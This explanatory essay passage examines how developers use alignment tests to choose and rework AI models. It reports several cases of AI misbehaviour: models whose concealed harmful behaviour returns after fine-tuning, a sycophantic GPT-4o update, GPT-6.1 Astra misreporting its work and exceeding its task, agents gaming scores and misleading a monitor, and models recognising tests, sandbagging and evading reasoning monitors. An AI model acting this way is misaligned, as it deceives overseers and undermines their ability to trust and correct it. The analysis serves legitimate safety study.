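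They also built language models that behave this way. The models passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After a single training step on ordinary instructions, they answered harmful requests, revealed data they were supposed to have forgotten, and lied. The effect persisted over hundreds of further steps.

Bakman and colleagues trained these models specifically to conceal the behaviour, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one by accident. A developer choosing among 50 seeds therefore has little reason to expect such an extreme case. But candidates with equal test scores could differ in how well their good behaviour survives fine-tuning, which the original test can't measure. The developer could give each finalist a small update like the one planned and repeat the alignment tests. That would take one short training run per finalist and a second round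 of testing, and the result would apply only to updates of that kind.

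## How AI developers have used tests to choose, reject and rework models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model had done well in most of its tests, but it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### The update that users preferred

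OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Engineers try out many small changes to the later stages of training, test each one separately, and combine the promising ones into a new model. For this update, the changes included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

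The combined model generally did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

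The second premise, that the tests measure what matters, failed here. People often like a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy can help a model do well in an A/B test. OpenAI also used the ratings as a reward in training, and it lists the same ratings among the results it looks at in A/B tests. Recruiting more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. Training 50 versions and releasing the one with the best ratings would probably have made the problem worse, because the winner would tend to be one of the most agreeable.

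After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. These changes would probably catch the same fault if it recurred, but OpenAI concedes that its tests won't catch everything, and a new kind of fault may again have no test. We also can't tell from one bad release how many bad candidates the same process had stopped.

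### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the results of internal alignment tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

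Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone than earlier ones to "laziness" when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to trade persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI seems to have set a minimum standard for staying within scope and for honest reporting, and to have rejected the model for falling below it. If OpenAI had averaged the scores instead, the gain in persistence might have made up for the loss in obedience.

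OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and put it through more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether it was developed from the rejected model. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

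GPT-6.2 Astra's test results are mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. The news reports give neither the rejected model's scores nor the pass mark, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed easily or narrowly.

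This case is good evidence that a developer will give up a planned launch because of alignment tests. It is weaker evidence about choosing among near-equivalent candidates, because OpenAI was judging one model against a standard. If OpenAI reworked that model until it passed, the earlier argument about repeated attempts applies, and outsiders could better judge the final pass if they knew how many versions had failed.

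### What developers publish about their tests

Large developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes its tests and safeguards. These cards include some comparisons of snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A language model then checked the transcripts for refusals and for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Anthropic did this to check whether it could trust its test results, not to choose which snapshot to release.

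Developers also write new tests after something goes wrong. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

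A drop from 48% to 0% is far too large to be luck on a test of reasonable size, though a model with a true failure rate of about 3% could still get through 100 attempts without failing. It is much less clear whether the improvement carries over to other situations. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. A developer choosing between the two models would have picked a different one on each test.

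Developers can also change their tests after releasing a model. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added the model's results on the new versions. Replacing tests breaks the comparison with earlier models unless the developer runs those models on the new versions too.

Outsiders often lack the details they need to judge a result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the card had "barely any details" about an internal hallucination test and left out even the number of items, without which nobody can estimate the measurement noise. They also described the industry's habit of re-running tests under different conditions to get better scores. This inflates results much as submitting many private variants to a leaderboard does.

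### Letting AI agents search for better-aligned models

Anthropic has published a much more detailed experiment on optimising alignment scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce bad behaviour. The paper also covers the two week-long runs with twelve agents mentioned earlier, but its main experiments each targeted one kind of failure.

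For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the scores. The agents could see each other's results. They were not allowed to use test items or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run. The agents reused the tests adaptively, because earlier scores guided later proposals.

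Three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks for each failure produced the score that the agents tried to raise. For a benchmark b whose best possible score is 1, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The final score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is only 30%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

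The table gives the best valid method's score for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
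| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

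A model can avoid bad behaviour by becoming less useful, so the researchers also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This check can miss moderate losses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on a 500-item test, the trained model could score more than 8 percentage points lower without the method being disqualified. The check also does not cover other abilities.

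### Did the gains hold up elsewhere?

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten failures, the method with the best hill-climbing score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the search produced real improvements, though beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test after more than a hundred attempts.

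For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the highest held-out score for two further checks. They acknowledge that this made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, so they used another test, Petri, for the final evaluation. Petri is a tool that simulates adversarial situations over several turns of conversation to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

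Higher hill-climbing scores went with better Petri results, so the agents do not seem to have reached the point where scores rise without behaviour improving. But this depended on having several benchmarks, as the result did not generalise when the agents optimised only one. Using several may help because a trick that works on one may fail on the others. For example, one jailbreak benchmark disguises harmful requests with a string of added text, another uses a role-play character, and a third rewords the requests.

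In another experiment, the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. Scores on the hill-climbing benchmarks stayed the same or improved, but on Petri the novel method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy. A developer who looked only at the hill-climbing scores would have missed the worse result on sycophancy.

According to the paper, each reported score is biased upwards because it is the highest from roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had noise of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. That would be a small part of most gains in the table, but a fifth of the gain for sycophancy.

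Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor reviewed 1,601 attempts afterwards, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. Because the agents exploited the winner's curse without anyone pointing it out to them, a developer who automates the search should count repeated submissions.

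### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Against jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

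The agents could learn from every result, whereas the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents also had far more attempts. Even if the quality of human and automated ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. The researchers therefore interpret the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

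Making many attempts is still an advantage if they are cheap. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips that train the models. The study paid human researchers $150 an hour, so the same money would buy less than seven hours of their time. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

### Reworking an unfinished Claude model

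All of these models were small, so Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had some alignment-related training but lacked most of what the released version received. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, searched for training data that would improve all ten behaviours together. It tested over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

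Because the agent optimised the Petri score directly, Petri was no longer a reserve test here. The 65% is a Petri score, so the winner's true result is probably somewhat lower. Anthropic's full training has to address many problems besides these ten, so the small number of examples doesn't mean that most of that training was unnecessary.

The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that agents can't optimise against a failure that has no benchmark, which is how sycophancy got through OpenAI's release process in 2025. Their experiment shows that repeated testing can improve measured behaviours without obviously making the tests unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that is trying to look safe.

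### Models that recognise the test

With the larger models, the researchers rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well only during the test, so developers may not be able to tell from its score how it acts when it doesn't expect to be graded.

Choosing the top scorer can make this worse by favouring candidates that recognise the test. Suppose 5 of 50 candidates recognise a test of 200 tasks. All 50 misbehave on 10% of tasks in use, but those five misbehave on only 2% in the test. They will each fail about 4 tasks, while the others will each fail about 20. The top scorer will almost certainly be one of the five, though it behaves no better in use than the rest. If all 50 recognised the test equally well, selection couldn't favour the ones that recognised it, but the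 developer would learn little about any of them from the scores.

OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario in front of it, such as how a grader will mark its answer. This reasoning is harmless in itself and may not change the model's answer. OpenAI recommends studying metagaming throughout training because a model may later stop mentioning it in its written reasoning. Counts based on that reasoning are therefore likely to be too low.

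OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that plants a forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard hacking problems. Astra never took the shortcut, but in about half of its attempts its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. In the other half, it may have avoided the shortcut without recognising the test, or it may have recognised the test without writing this down, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

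GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be harder to test than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes. It was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. Thezvi suspects that it recognised some tests of dangerous biological knowledge and held back on them. A real loss of ability could also explain its lower scores.

Selecting or training on alignment tests may not have caused the increase between these two models. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more capable in several areas, and a more capable model may be better at noticing that a situation is artificial. A direct experiment would start several copies from the same checkpoint, select some for their alignment scores and others at random, and compare how often each group recognises new tests. A similar comparison could measure the effect of training on the tests.

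Anthropic's search on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint measured both evaluation awareness and the alignment score for each method. Plotting these against each other would show whether models with better scores tended to recognise tests more often. A developer choosing among finished candidates could make the same comparison and distrust a top scorer that recognises tests unusually often. Because this would miss a model that recognises tests without saying so, the developer would also need tests that closely resemble ordinary work, and monitoring after release.
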